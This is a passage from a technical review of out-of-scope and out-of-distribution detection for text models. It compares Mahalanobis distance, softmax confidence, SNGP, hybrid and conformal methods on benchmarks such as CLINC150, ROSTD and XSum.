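Podolskiy and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary classifiers on the in-scope requests without changing the training, and compared softmax confidence with the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Their simplest classifier is a bag of words, which counts the words in a request and ignores their order. The convolutional network uses fixed word vectors and is not itself pretrained. The last column gives the false positive rate at 95%.

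| Model and score | AUROC | AUPR | Out-of-scope requests admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, softmax | 0.915 | 0.667 | 43.9% |
| Convolutional network, softmax | 0.941 | 0.808 | 24.4% |
| Convolutional network, Mahalanobis | 0.952 | 0.762 | 27.8% |
| BERT-base, Mahalanobis | 0.973 | 0.886 | 12.5% |
| RoBERTa, softmax | 0.971 | 0.912 | 12.5% |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 0.984 | 0.945 | 7.3% |

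On BERT, the Mahalanobis distance performs about as well as SNGP, with an AUROC of 0.973 ± 0.001 compared with 0.969 ± 0.010. This is important because the distance needs only a few means and one covariance matrix, computed after ordinary fine-tuning, while SNGP redesigns the output layer. Podolskiy and colleagues conclude that the distance outperforms SNGP, but the figures do not support that, since the gap is less than half of SNGP's margin. They also copied SNGP's result from the paper by Liu and colleagues instead of running the method themselves.

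The two groups may not have run the same test. Podolskiy and colleagues use 100 training requests per intent, while Liu and colleagues report 150 "training sentences" per service. This may only be a difference in wording, because training, validation and test requests together come to 150 per intent. The out-of-scope counts are harder to reconcile. Liu and colleagues report 1,500, while Podolskiy and colleagues use 1,100, including 100 for validation.

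A bigger problem is that the BERT baseline seems too weak. The plain BERT of Liu and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.897, while the bag of words has 0.915. It would be surprising if a pretrained transformer were worse than a word count at detecting out-of-scope requests, though BERT does better by AUPR (0.757 against 0.667). Podolskiy and colleagues also tested BERT with softmax confidence but left the result out of their main table. That might have been a stronger baseline. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on only five requests per intent, and its softmax confidence still had an AUROC of 0.941.

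One possible cause is the training schedule. Liu and colleagues trained SNGP for 40 passes through the data, but mention 150 passes at twice the step size for "the original BERT model". If the baseline was trained that way, the extra passes and larger steps could have made it much more overconfident. This is a conjecture, but it means the rise from 0.897 to 0.969 probably overstates what SNGP adds to a well-tuned BERT.

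The choice of encoder matters about as much as the choice of score. RoBERTa with plain softmax confidence reaches 0.971, matching both distance-aware methods on BERT. Replacing softmax confidence with the Mahalanobis distance adds 0.013 and cuts the share of out-of-scope requests admitted from 12.5% to 7.3%. When Podolskiy and colleagues replaced BERT and RoBERTa with distilled versions, smaller networks trained to imitate them, softmax detection got worse but Mahalanobis detection did not.

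### Why the distance works on fine-tuned embeddings

Podolskiy and colleagues explain the result by the shape of the embedding space. In RoBERTa fine-tuned on CLINC150, the average cosine between two class means is 0, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so the means are nearly at right angles. They all have a length of about 19.75, so they lie close to a sphere, and two of them are typically about 28 units apart (19.75 × √2). An in-scope request has an average cosine of 0.96 with the mean of its own class. If it is as long as that mean, it lies less than 6 units away. Each intent therefore forms a tight cluster far from the others. The class means are less separated in direction in the convolutional network, where their average cosine is 0.35.

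Tight clusters alone can't explain the result, because Euclidean distance to the nearest mean would then work well too, and it was far worse in their comparison. The explanation also depends on direction. The 150 means span at most 149 directions around their common centre, which leaves more than 600 others in a 768-dimensional embedding. In-scope requests hardly vary in those other directions because they stay close to the means, but out-of-scope requests do.

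Unlike the Euclidean distance, the Mahalanobis distance gives a large weight to deviations in these low-variance directions. Podolskiy and colleagues split each test request's distance into one term per principal component, and the terms after the 150th were large for out-of-scope requests and small for in-scope ones. Neither RoBERTa before fine-tuning nor the convolutional network showed this pattern.

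This agrees with Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that the low-variance directions held most of the evidence of novelty in images. But this geometry was observed in one kind of model, and the Mahalanobis distance does not require it, since the convolutional network lacks it and still reaches 0.952. Podolskiy and colleagues also warn that the useful geometry could be lost if the classifier overfits.

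### ROSTD and SNIPS

The other two datasets in their comparison are ROSTD and SNIPS. ROSTD has 30,000 training requests with 12 intents, or 3 in a coarser version, and its out-of-scope requests are mainly subjective, vague or highly emotional remarks. SNIPS has only 7 intents and no out-of-scope requests, so researchers leave some intents out of training and treat them as out-of-scope.

| Method | ROSTD, 12 intents | ROSTD, 3 intents | SNIPS |
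|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, softmax | 0.942 | 0.980 | 0.924 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.835 |
| Convolutional network, softmax | 0.952 | 0.970 | 0.937 |
| Convolutional network, Mahalanobis | 0.981 | 0.990 | 0.871 |
| RoBERTa, softmax | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.953 |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.976 |

The previous leading method, the likelihood ratio, compares a request's probability under a language model trained on in-scope data with its probability under a second model trained on a noisy copy of that data.

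ROSTD is too easy a test to distinguish between the better methods, since a word count scores 0.98 on the coarser version. SNIPS is more informative because the Mahalanobis distance does worse there than softmax confidence when used with the convolutional network. Its AUROC also varies by 0.094 between runs. The distance works well only if the embeddings are good. Even for RoBERTa, the SNIPS results vary by about 0.02, depending on which intents are hidden. For example, if the classifier knows the intent for finding film screenings and the hidden one is the search for creative works, training on the known intents does little to teach it the difference.

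### The errors that remain

Some of the worst errors on CLINC150 come from mislabeled data. Podolskiy and colleagues found a request for today's weather forecast labeled out-of-scope, although weather is one of the 150 intents. A detector that correctly accepts this request is marked wrong. At an AUROC of 0.984, such items account for a growing share of the remaining error, so small differences between top scores should not carry much weight.

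Other errors are real, such as when the assistant can send text messages and the detector wrongly accepts a request to read one. The detector also mistakes a question about an actress's age for "how old are you?", which users ask the assistant about itself. These requests are close to in-scope ones, and only the requested action is new. A request to cancel a transfer would pose the same problem for the bank's chatbot if it can only make transfers. Podolskiy and colleagues call this the greatest challenge for the method. ROSTD also posed the opposite problem, with in-scope test requests that were worded differently from the training data.

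### Five examples per intent

A new chatbot rarely has 100 examples of every intent. Talur and colleagues repeated the experiment with five per intent, drawing a new training set 20 times. The Mahalanobis distance no longer performed best, and on the small datasets it did much worse than softmax confidence. This happened because the distance uses the inverse of the embeddings' covariance matrix. Five requests for each of ROSTD's 12 intents give only 60 embeddings, too few for a covariance matrix in 768 dimensions to have an inverse.

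Software usually falls back on a pseudoinverse, which gives zero weight to every direction without variance. This is an especially poor choice here because out-of-scope requests would stand out in those directions. Talur and colleagues confirmed the diagnosis by keeping the same model, fine-tuned on 60 requests, and computing its covariance from all 30,000. The AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.989, which shows that the embeddings were already good enough.

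Their remedy, called shrinkage, mixes the estimated matrix S with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

S′ = 0.9 · S + 0.1 · (average variance) · I

A direction with no variance in the sample now has a tenth of the average variance, so deviations along it count heavily instead of being ignored.

| Dataset, five examples per intent | Embeddings for the covariance | Ordinary covariance | Shrinkage | Softmax |
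|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 intents | 15 | 0.714 | 0.949 | 0.930 |
| SNIPS, 5 intents | 25 | 0.766 | 0.902 | 0.893 |
| ROSTD, 12 intents | 60 | 0.851 | 0.944 | 0.921 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.941 |

Shrinkage fixes the distance score, but the score then beats softmax only narrowly, often by less than the variation between repeats. The energy score does as well on CLINC150, at 0.950. A developer with little data therefore gains less from measuring distances than one with a full training set. On ROSTD, most of the improvement came with the first 400 embeddings, and the covariance formula that Talur and colleagues use needs no labels, so a few hundred unlabelled requests might be enough if few of them are out of scope.

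They also found that detection gets harder as intents are added. Going from 3 to 20 CLINC150 intents brought out-of-scope requests 20% closer to the nearest class mean, because more intents leave less of the embedding space empty.

### Prompted language models

All of these results come from classifiers that are small by current standards. A large language model can do the task without task-specific training, given the list of intents and the option to answer that none applies. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, with a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier on the plus version of CLINC150. The RoBERTa classifier had an additional out-of-scope class, learned from examples in the training set.

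| Model | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | Out-of-scope F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 90.7% | 36.4% | 51.7% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 96.0% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 89.2% | 85.6% | 85.0% |

Recall is the share of out-of-scope requests that a model catches, and F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Rodrigues and Vas call the two main models' in-scope accuracies comparable, although they differ by seven points. They attribute Claude's better detection to its knowledge of the world.

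Another explanation, that RoBERTa rejected too few requests, fits the numbers at least as well. A recall of 58.1% and an F1 of 73.0% imply a precision of about 98%, so nearly everything it rejected was truly out of scope. Its training data included 250 out-of-scope examples among more than 15,000, and it had no separate threshold to adjust.

The results of Podolskiy and colleagues allow an estimate of how the same kind of encoder would do with a distance score. With a threshold that admits 95% of in-scope requests, RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis distance wrongly rejects 225 of the 4,500 in-scope requests and catches 927 of the 1,000 out-of-scope ones, for a precision of 80%, a recall of 93% and an F1 of 86%. Claude's figures imply that it caught 856 and wrongly rejected about 160, which gives an F1 about one point lower. The estimate combines averages from separate experiments, so a difference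 that small is not meaningful, and the 2021 method, which had seen no out-of-scope examples in training, performs about as well as a prompted model from current research. This suggests that the extra class, rather than the encoder, explains the weaker result in the comparison.

Rodrigues and Vas tested one language model, and they expect larger ones to change the absolute numbers. The stronger practical case for prompting is that it can handle new intents without retraining. The researchers split the 150 intents between two imaginary apps and trained RoBERTa on the first. RoBERTa scored 96.8% on that app and 0% on the second, whose labels it could not produce. Claude scored about 94% on both after they changed the prompt. But Claude was much slower, with a median response time of 981 ms compared with RoBERTa's 2.4 ms.

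A language model can also supply the standard detection scores without writing an answer. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) computes softmax confidence and energy from the model's logits for the first token of each class name, and Mahalanobis and cosine distances from the model's embedding of the sentence.

### Embedding detectors in 2025 and 2026

Recent embedding methods often leave the encoder frozen. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, use a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters, a fifth of BERT's size. They divide each intent's training requests into two clusters and draw a boundary around each cluster at the average distance from its centre plus a multiple of the standard deviation. They measure distance with a simplified Mahalanobis distance that uses each coordinate's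 variance but ignores correlations. The method classifies a request as out of scope if it falls outside every boundary. Using two clusters per intent addresses the earlier problem with lost-card messages, where a single mean can fall in a gap between two groups.

A share of the CLINC150 intents was hidden during training and treated as out of scope. In this design, the F1 depends heavily on how many intents the model knows. When it knows 25% of them, at least three quarters of the test requests are out of scope, so a program that rejects every request has an F1 of about 0.86 or higher.

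| Intents known | Reject everything | Softmax confidence | Best earlier method tested | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 75% | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The 0.95 in the first row is thus less impressive than the 0.87 in the last. The method beats earlier ones by one or two points, and Xu and colleagues used some out-of-scope requests to choose the width of its boundaries. It is also worse at recognizing the known intents. When 75% of intents are known, its average F1 on them is 0.66, compared with 0.89 for the best competitor. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the separate classifier that follows the detector, which they note could be replaced with another.

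In *DROID*, Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) instead supply the missing out-of-scope training examples. They train a small classifier, with an extra out-of-scope class, on the joined outputs of two frozen sentence encoders. The examples for that class are general-knowledge questions and artificial embeddings, each a random mixture of two requests with different intents. The mixtures fill the space between the known clusters, where out-of-scope requests that resemble known intents should fall. The authors report gains of 8 to 20% in out-of-scope F1 over recent methods, with the largest gains when labels are scarce.

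In-scope accuracy on CLINC150 is now close to its ceiling. *DeepOpen* (2026) reaches 98.0% with four encoders, up from 96.5% for plain BERT in 2020. Rejecting out-of-scope requests has more room for improvement, and results vary by dataset. Without out-of-scope training examples, *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), a library that builds intent classifiers automatically, has an out-of-scope F1 of 0.76 on SNIPS but 0.43 on Banking77, whose 77 intents all concern banking.

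RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis distance achieves an AUROC of 0.984 on the full CLINC150 test, the highest reported in these studies. Newer work mostly reports F1 at a single threshold on its own data splits, so it neither confirms nor overturns this result.

### Requests from real users

The weakest results come from working chatbots. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) labelled 6,492 requests from a system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. A small BERT-like model first classifies each request. A novelty score then measures the error in reconstructing the request's embedding from a combination of stored training embeddings. If the error is large, the request goes to Llama 3.1-8B, an open language model, which receives the classifier's top three intents and either picks one or rejects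 them all.

Zaera and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama without any out-of-scope data. They took in-scope requests, offered the model three wrong intents for each, and made "out of scope" the correct answer. When Llama decided on every request, this training raised out-of-scope recall from 40% to 70%. Precision stayed at 51%, so about half of the requests the system rejected were in scope. On CLINC150, the RoBERTa detector's precision was about 80% at a recall of 93%. The two datasets have different numbers of intents and different shares of out-of-scope requests. That share affects precision but not recall.

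The novelty score was useful for choosing which requests to send to Llama. When Llama was not fine-tuned, the system's overall F1 fell as Llama received more requests, from 0.83 when it received only the most unfamiliar ones to 0.75 when it received all of them. With fine-tuning, F1 stayed between 0.85 and 0.86 at every threshold, so the small classifier could handle the familiar requests without hurting performance.

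## Does an unfamiliar embedding mean a wrong answer in text classification?

Text classifiers make many of their mistakes on familiar inputs, so detecting unfamiliar embeddings can catch only some of them. In the bank's chatbot, for example, a distance score would pass the ambiguous "My card and my money are gone" and flag the slang message "Me card's been nicked, mate", which the classifier gets right.

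In selective classification, a model answers the inputs it is most certain about and leaves the rest to a person. *GCUL* (2026), a study of emotion labels for short texts, describes this as a trade-off between coverage, the share of inputs that the model answers, and selective risk, which measures its errors on those answers. Researchers often summarize the trade-off by adding up the error rates at every level of coverage, a sum called the area under the risk-coverage curve. Suppose a model answers four messages in order of certainty and gets one wrong. If the wrong answer is the least certain, the error rates after one, two, three and four answers are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which sum to 0.25. If the wrong answer is the most certain, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which sum to 2.08. A lower sum is better, but it grows with the size of the test set, so it only allows comparisons within one dataset.

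### Distance against softmax, dropout and ensembles

In *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022) tested how well different uncertainty scores find a model's mistakes. They fine-tuned two pretrained transformers, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, on four tasks. The models had to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA). In the fourth task, CoNLL-2003, they had to mark the words that belong to names, such as those of people and places. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve for ELECTRA, averaged over six random seeds.

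| Method | MRPC | SST-2 | CoLA | CoNLL-2003, by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 22.3 | 17.9 | 49.5 | 6.1 |
| Softmax with spectral normalization | 18.8 | 19.0 | 81.3 | 7.5 |
| SNGP | 14.5 | 16.1 | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 20 passes | 14.4 | 14.0 | 43.0 | 6.0 |
| Ensemble of five models | 13.0 | 12.1 | 43.7 | 4.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 13.7 | 13.1 | 41.7 | 10.3 |
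| Mahalanobis with spectral normalization | 13.4 | 11.8 | 40.1 | 7.2 |

The Mahalanobis distance clearly beat softmax confidence on the three sentence tasks and roughly matched dropout and the ensemble, which need many times as much computation. On MRPC, which has about 400 test pairs, it cut the average error rate across coverage levels from about 5.5% to 3.4%. Results with DeBERTa were similar. SNGP beat softmax on MRPC and SST-2 but not on CoLA, and did worse than the Mahalanobis distance on all three.

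A distance score can find mistakes in ordinary test data, probably because fine-tuning pulls each class into a tight cluster, so an ambiguous sentence that falls between two clusters is far from both. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with class means at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the midpoint has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4 from each mean if the variance is 1. If training reduces the variance to 0.25, the squared distance rises to 16. The distance then measures some ambiguity as well as novelty, but only if the classes are well separated.

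On CoNLL-2003, only the ensemble clearly improved on softmax; the distance-based methods did not. SNGP's area was nine times that of softmax. Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute this to SNGP being designed to classify whole inputs rather than label each word in a sequence.

The effect of spectral normalization is harder to judge. It lowered the Mahalanobis area on all three sentence tasks with both models, but each difference was smaller than the variation between seeds in at least one version, with or without normalization. Vazhentsev and colleagues also chose the normalized version's settings by minimizing this area on validation data. Like SNGP on BERT, their method constrains only one matrix, in the classification head.

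Rescaling that matrix cannot by itself change a Mahalanobis distance. Halving every embedding reduces both the squared deviations and the variances to a quarter, so their ratio stays the same. Any benefit must come from how the constraint alters training. With softmax confidence, the constraint improved results on MRPC but worsened them on the other three tasks, by a wide margin on CoLA.

Some of the distance score's advantage over softmax also depends on how the baseline was trained. Adding a penalty for confident errors to the training loss reduced softmax's area on MRPC from 22.3 to 14.6, close to the distance score's 13.7. But the same penalty raised softmax's area on CoLA from 49.5 to 57.0.

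Vazhentsev and colleagues also simulated a system in which a person labels the most uncertain inputs without error. The model alone got 88.4% of MRPC pairs right, and sending a random fifth of them to the person would raise that to about 90.7%.

| Score that selects the pairs | Accuracy after a person labels 20% | After a person labels 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 94.7% | 96.8% |
| Mahalanobis with spectral normalization | 95.2% | 98.5% |
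| Ensemble of five models | 95.6% | 98.2% |

When the person labeled 20%, Monte Carlo dropout was best, with 96.0%, but any reasonable score gave most of the benefit. The distance score beat softmax by half a percentage point, or about two sentence pairs, at that level and by about seven pairs when the person labeled 40%.

### SNGP on dark patterns

Dark patterns are designs that manipulate users, such as the message "Hurry! Only 2 left in stock". In *Uncertainty Quantification for Transformer Models for Dark-Pattern Detection*, Muñoz, Huertas-García and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on 2,356 short website texts, half of them dark patterns. They tried three kinds of output layer on five pretrained models: an ordinary dense layer, SNGP, and a Bayesian layer, whose weights are drawn at random ten times to measure how much the predictions vary.

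To see whether the variance indicated mistakes, they compared accuracy on the 10% of test texts with the highest variance and the 10% with the lowest, about 47 texts in each group.

| Model | Accuracy, dense layer | Accuracy, SNGP | SNGP, most / least uncertain tenth | Bayesian, most / least uncertain tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 95.5% | 95.7% | 95.7% / 95.7% | 74.5% / 100% |
| Nomic Embed | 95.6% | 95.8% | 97.9% / 97.9% | 74.5% / 100% |
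| Mamba | 92.4% | 90.0% | 74.5% / 89.4% | 63.8% / 97.9% |
| Llama 2 | 92.1% | 88.7% | 95.7% / 95.7% | 63.8% / 100% |
| Mistral | 94.1% | 61.7% | 68.1% / 57.4% | 68.1% / 100% |

The Bayesian layer's variance separated likely mistakes from likely correct answers in all five models. SNGP's variance did so only in Mamba, the one model that is not a transformer. Mistral was more accurate on the texts with the highest SNGP variance than on those with the lowest. BERT, Nomic and Llama were equally accurate on both groups, which Muñoz and colleagues interpret as stability. For selective classification this is a failure, because declining the most uncertain texts would remove no more mistakes than declining the least uncertain ones.

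With Nomic, the high-variance texts included "Arthritis Aids" and "Irwin", and the low-variance ones included "Only a few more left!". A stray name is unusual in this dataset but easy to recognize as not a sales trick. Nomic classified 46 of its 47 most uncertain texts correctly, so SNGP may have measured novelty well enough on a task where novelty had little to do with error.

The comparison has two limits. Muñoz and colleagues tested SNGP's variance but not its class probabilities, which also reflect ambiguity and might have identified more of the mistakes. They also kept Llama and Mistral frozen because memory was limited. With these models, SNGP had only 1,024 trainable parameters, compared with 4.2 million in the dense layer, which could explain much of Mistral's low accuracy. With BERT, SNGP was nearly as fast as the dense layer (30 ms per text versus 27 ms) and much faster than the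 Bayesian one (280 ms).

### A hybrid of distance and softmax

Toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, so the labels of many comments are open to dispute. *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023) covers five datasets of toxic or hateful text and three other ambiguous tasks. With two models tested on each dataset, the Mahalanobis distance beat softmax confidence in 8 of 16 comparisons. It cut the area by more than half on ParaDetox, a set of toxic and neutral sentences, but raised it by a third on Amazon product reviews with five possible ratings.

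Their remedy, hybrid uncertainty quantification (HUQ), uses both scores. Because a squared distance and a probability have different units, HUQ first replaces each with its rank in a reference dataset, where a higher rank means greater uncertainty. It then applies one of three rules:

- If the distance is below a threshold and softmax is fairly confident, the text is familiar and clear. Its score is its softmax rank among the familiar texts only.
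- If the distance is below the threshold but softmax uncertainty is above a second threshold, the text is familiar and ambiguous. Its score is its softmax rank among all texts.
- If the distance is above the first threshold, the score is (1 − α) · (distance rank) + α · (softmax rank), where α is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the bank has 1,000 reference messages, and the 200 with the smallest distances count as familiar. Let α be 0.5, and let a softmax rank above 950 count as ambiguous. The ranks below are invented for illustration.

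| Message | Distance rank | Softmax rank | Hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What's my balance?" | 50 | 100 | 30, its softmax rank among the 200 familiar messages |
| "My card and my money are gone" | 150 | 970 | 970 |
| "Me card's been nicked, mate" | 900 | 200 | 550 |
| "Will it rain in Leeds tomorrow?" | 990 | 700 | 845 |

The ambiguous message gets the highest score even though its embedding is familiar. The slang message gets a middling score because the classifier is confident about it. Vazhentsev and colleagues keep softmax in the third rule because classifiers often generalize to unfamiliar text, so their confidence is still somewhat informative there.

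The next table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve for ELECTRA. The last column compares the hybrid with the better of the two single scores.

| Dataset | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Hybrid | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 27.2 | 11.8 | 11.3 | −5% |
| ToxiGen, implicit hate | 71.0 | 66.2 | 63.7 | −4% |
| Jigsaw, online comments | 112 | 101 | 95 | −6% |
| Twitter, hateful and offensive posts | 887 | 913 | 878 | −1% |
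| ImplicitHate | 380 | 386 | 386 | +2% |
| 20 Newsgroups, topics of posts | 433 | 436 | 383 | −12% |
| SST-5, film reviews on five levels | 446 | 459 | 434 | −3% |
| Amazon | 3,529 | 4,693 | 3,551 | +1% |

The hybrid beat both single scores on six of the eight datasets, and did so with BERT too. Its gains on toxicity are modest, and most are smaller than the variation between training runs. The strongest reason to use the hybrid is that it avoids the distance score's large failures, as on Amazon, while keeping that score's large success on ParaDetox. It adds less than 5% to prediction time, while an ensemble of five models adds 400%. It also outperformed the ensemble on ParaDetox, 20 Newsgroups and SST-5.

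Much of the benefit may come from averaging the two ranks. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that α, which sets the weights in this average, was the most influential setting. In the models they used to illustrate its effect, the familiarity threshold was zero for ParaDetox, SST-5 and Amazon, so the first two rules never applied. On Amazon, α was 0.9, so the distance received only a tenth of the weight.

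They suspect that the hybrid helps less when the test data have shifted away from the training data, because unfamiliar inputs then cause most mistakes and a density score already finds them. To check, they trained a classifier to tell test embeddings from training embeddings. The classifier's F1 was highest on Amazon, Jigsaw and ImplicitHate, where the hybrid's gains were small. But with ELECTRA, a density score with a separate covariance for each class did worse than softmax on all three datasets, which contradicts the claim that a density score already finds these mistakes.

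The F1 figures may not measure shift. The reported F1 for Amazon reviews is 0.75, but a classifier that labelled every review "test" would have an F1 of 0.74 if "test" was the positive class, because there were about 29,600 test reviews and 20,700 sampled training reviews.

Some of the recorded mistakes may also be correct answers. One Jigsaw comment ends by calling someone a moron. The model labelled it toxic, but its official label is neutral. The comment was familiar by the distance score, while softmax and the hybrid ranked it as more uncertain than 93% of the test set. The evaluation counts this as a mistake that the hybrid detected, although the label looks wrong and the model's answer looks right. Flagging the comment is still useful if a person reviews it, but some of the measured gain comes from finding doubtful labels.

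### Abstaining in medical text

Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) study selective prediction for AI-assisted diagnosis, where a system withholds its decision if it is not confident. Their three tasks are predicting from the text of hospital records whether a patient will die, assigning medical codes to records, and sorting outpatient visits into one of several classes. The usual Mahalanobis score is poorly suited to the coding task, because a record can have several codes and the score measures the distance to only one class mean.

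### Conformal prediction on embeddings

None of the scores so far guarantees that a wrong answer will look uncertain. Conformal prediction offers a guarantee of another kind. Instead of a single label, it returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, apply it to the embeddings of BERT and RoBERTa in a method called CONFIDE. For a text x and a candidate label y, CONFIDE computes

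A(x, y) = (average distance to the k nearest training embeddings with label y) / (average distance to the k nearest with other labels)

A low value means that the text lies among examples of that label. CONFIDE also computes this score for a separate calibration set, using each text's correct label. It then gives every candidate label of a new text a p-value:

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as A(x, y)) / (1 + number of calibration texts)

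The prediction set contains every label whose p-value exceeds ε, the error rate the user accepts. With 99 calibration texts and ε = 0.05, CONFIDE drops a label only if its score is among the five highest of the 100. If the new text comes from the same source as the calibration texts, its correct label's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. That score is therefore in the top five at most 5% of the time, so the set contains the correct label at least 95% of the time.

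This argument holds no matter how poor the embeddings are. Poor embeddings make the sets larger, and a set that lists every label always includes the correct one but gives the user no information. In one example from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the distances to the two classes were almost the same, at 0.16 to 0.17, and CONFIDE returned both answers, after which a person could take over.

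A large set does not show whether a text is ambiguous or unfamiliar. The ratio is 1 whether the text's average distance to examples of each class is 0.02 or 0.8. Dividing one distance by the other cancels the overall distance from the data, much as softmax cancels the overall level of the logits.

Vellore and Jha also used the label with the highest p-value as an ordinary prediction. This distance-based method was more accurate on most tasks, usually by a small margin. With RoBERTa-base, accuracy rose from 84.1% to 85.0% on CoLA and from 72.2% to 73.7% on RTE, which tests whether one sentence implies another. But on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, it fell from 74.7% to 43.0%. The best results often came from early or intermediate layers, not the last one.

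One of the largest gains is misleading. With BERT-tiny, a two-layer model, CoLA accuracy rose from 58.6% to 69.0%, but about 69% of the test sentences are acceptable, so labeling every sentence acceptable would do about as well. In a separate analysis of coverage on this task, the prediction sets never contained the correct label for unacceptable sentences once ε exceeded 0.25.

The basic guarantee allows such imbalances because it averages over all texts. On BoolQ, BERT-tiny answered "true" to 906 of the 1,237 questions whose correct answer was "false". Overall coverage looked close to the target because high coverage of the "true" questions offset low coverage of the "false" ones. Calibrating each class separately extends the guarantee to every class. In practice, this greatly improved coverage of the "false" questions, but that coverage remained below the target at low values of ε.

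Both versions of the guarantee require exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration texts and the new text is equally likely. A shift in the data breaks this condition. Suppose a bank calibrates on typed chat for 95% coverage, then starts receiving transcripts of phone calls. If the correct label's score exceeds the old cutoff for 30% of the transcripts, the sets contain the correct label only 70% of the time, but the software still reports 95%. Vellore and Jha found that no method they tested reached its target when exchangeability failed.

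Restoring the guarantee requires labelled transcripts for a new calibration set, which the bank will not have when the calls begin. The bank could use a separate novelty score to detect that the inputs have changed, but not to measure how far coverage has fallen.

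## Can embeddings show that a document or question lies outside what a text generator was tuned for?

A text generator has no classes, so a novelty score can't use distances from class means. But a summarizer or translator produces two embeddings that a score can use instead, one for its input and one for its output.

### Task text against web text

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) adapt the relative Mahalanobis distance to models with an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output token by token. They average the encoder's final-layer vectors over all input tokens to get one embedding per input. They fit one Gaussian to the embeddings of the task's training inputs and another to those of a background of broad web text. The score is an input's squared Mahalanobis distance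 to the task Gaussian minus its squared distance to the web Gaussian, so a positive score means that the input fits the web text better.

The output score applies the same subtraction to the average of the decoder's vectors. Its task Gaussian comes from the reference summaries or translations in the training data, while its web Gaussian comes from the outputs the model generates from web text, so nobody has to write reference summaries of web pages. The background also includes the model's poor outputs on strange inputs, which increases the contrast with good ones.

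Ren and colleagues also tried a simpler detector, a logistic regression that separates task embeddings from web embeddings. If the two Gaussians had the same covariance, the relative distance would reduce to such a classifier, because the quadratic terms would cancel.

### Summarizing news and dialogue

Their summarizer was PEGASUS, a pretrained encoder-decoder model fine-tuned on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. They fitted each Gaussian to 10,000 texts and tested the scores on news from other publishers, stories from Reddit and chat dialogues. The baseline was perplexity, which measures how improbable the output is under the model. The table gives AUROC.

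| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom (38 publishers) | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Input, Mahalanobis | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Input, relative | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Output, Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Output, relative | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Output, logistic regression | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

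Perplexity does worse than chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles, so the model is typically more confident about them than about BBC articles. Stock phrases may be one cause. For several of these articles, PEGASUS wrote "All images are copyrighted", a sentence that a model can assign a high probability whatever the article says. Averaging perplexity over ten passes with dropout raised the AUROC only to 0.497.

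Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues found a similar failure in translation in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023). When they gave French sentences to a model tuned to translate English into German, it often copied the French unchanged and with high confidence. For one copied sentence, uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.05 when measured by sequence probability and 0.97 when measured by the Mahalanobis distance of the input. Most of the ensembles they tested did worse than chance at detecting these inputs.

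Some of the best results may come from superficial differences in the text. The distance had an AUROC of 1.00 on audiobook transcripts, but the examples printed in the paper are entirely in capital letters, which a one-line program could detect. The AUROC was 0.75 on Reddit comments, which are a more realistic shift.

### Legal text that looked familiar

For translation, Ren and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on English-French sentence pairs from a 2015 translation competition. The input's relative distance detected sentences from the Koran, software manuals and film subtitles with AUROCs of about 0.96. On legal text the AUROC was only 0.389, so a random legal sentence usually scored as less novel than a random held-out sentence from the training source. Using a different background lowered the AUROC to 0.269.

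| Test set | AUROC, relative distance of input | Distinct words also in training sample | Translation quality (BLEURT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training source | – | 45.4% | 0.674 |
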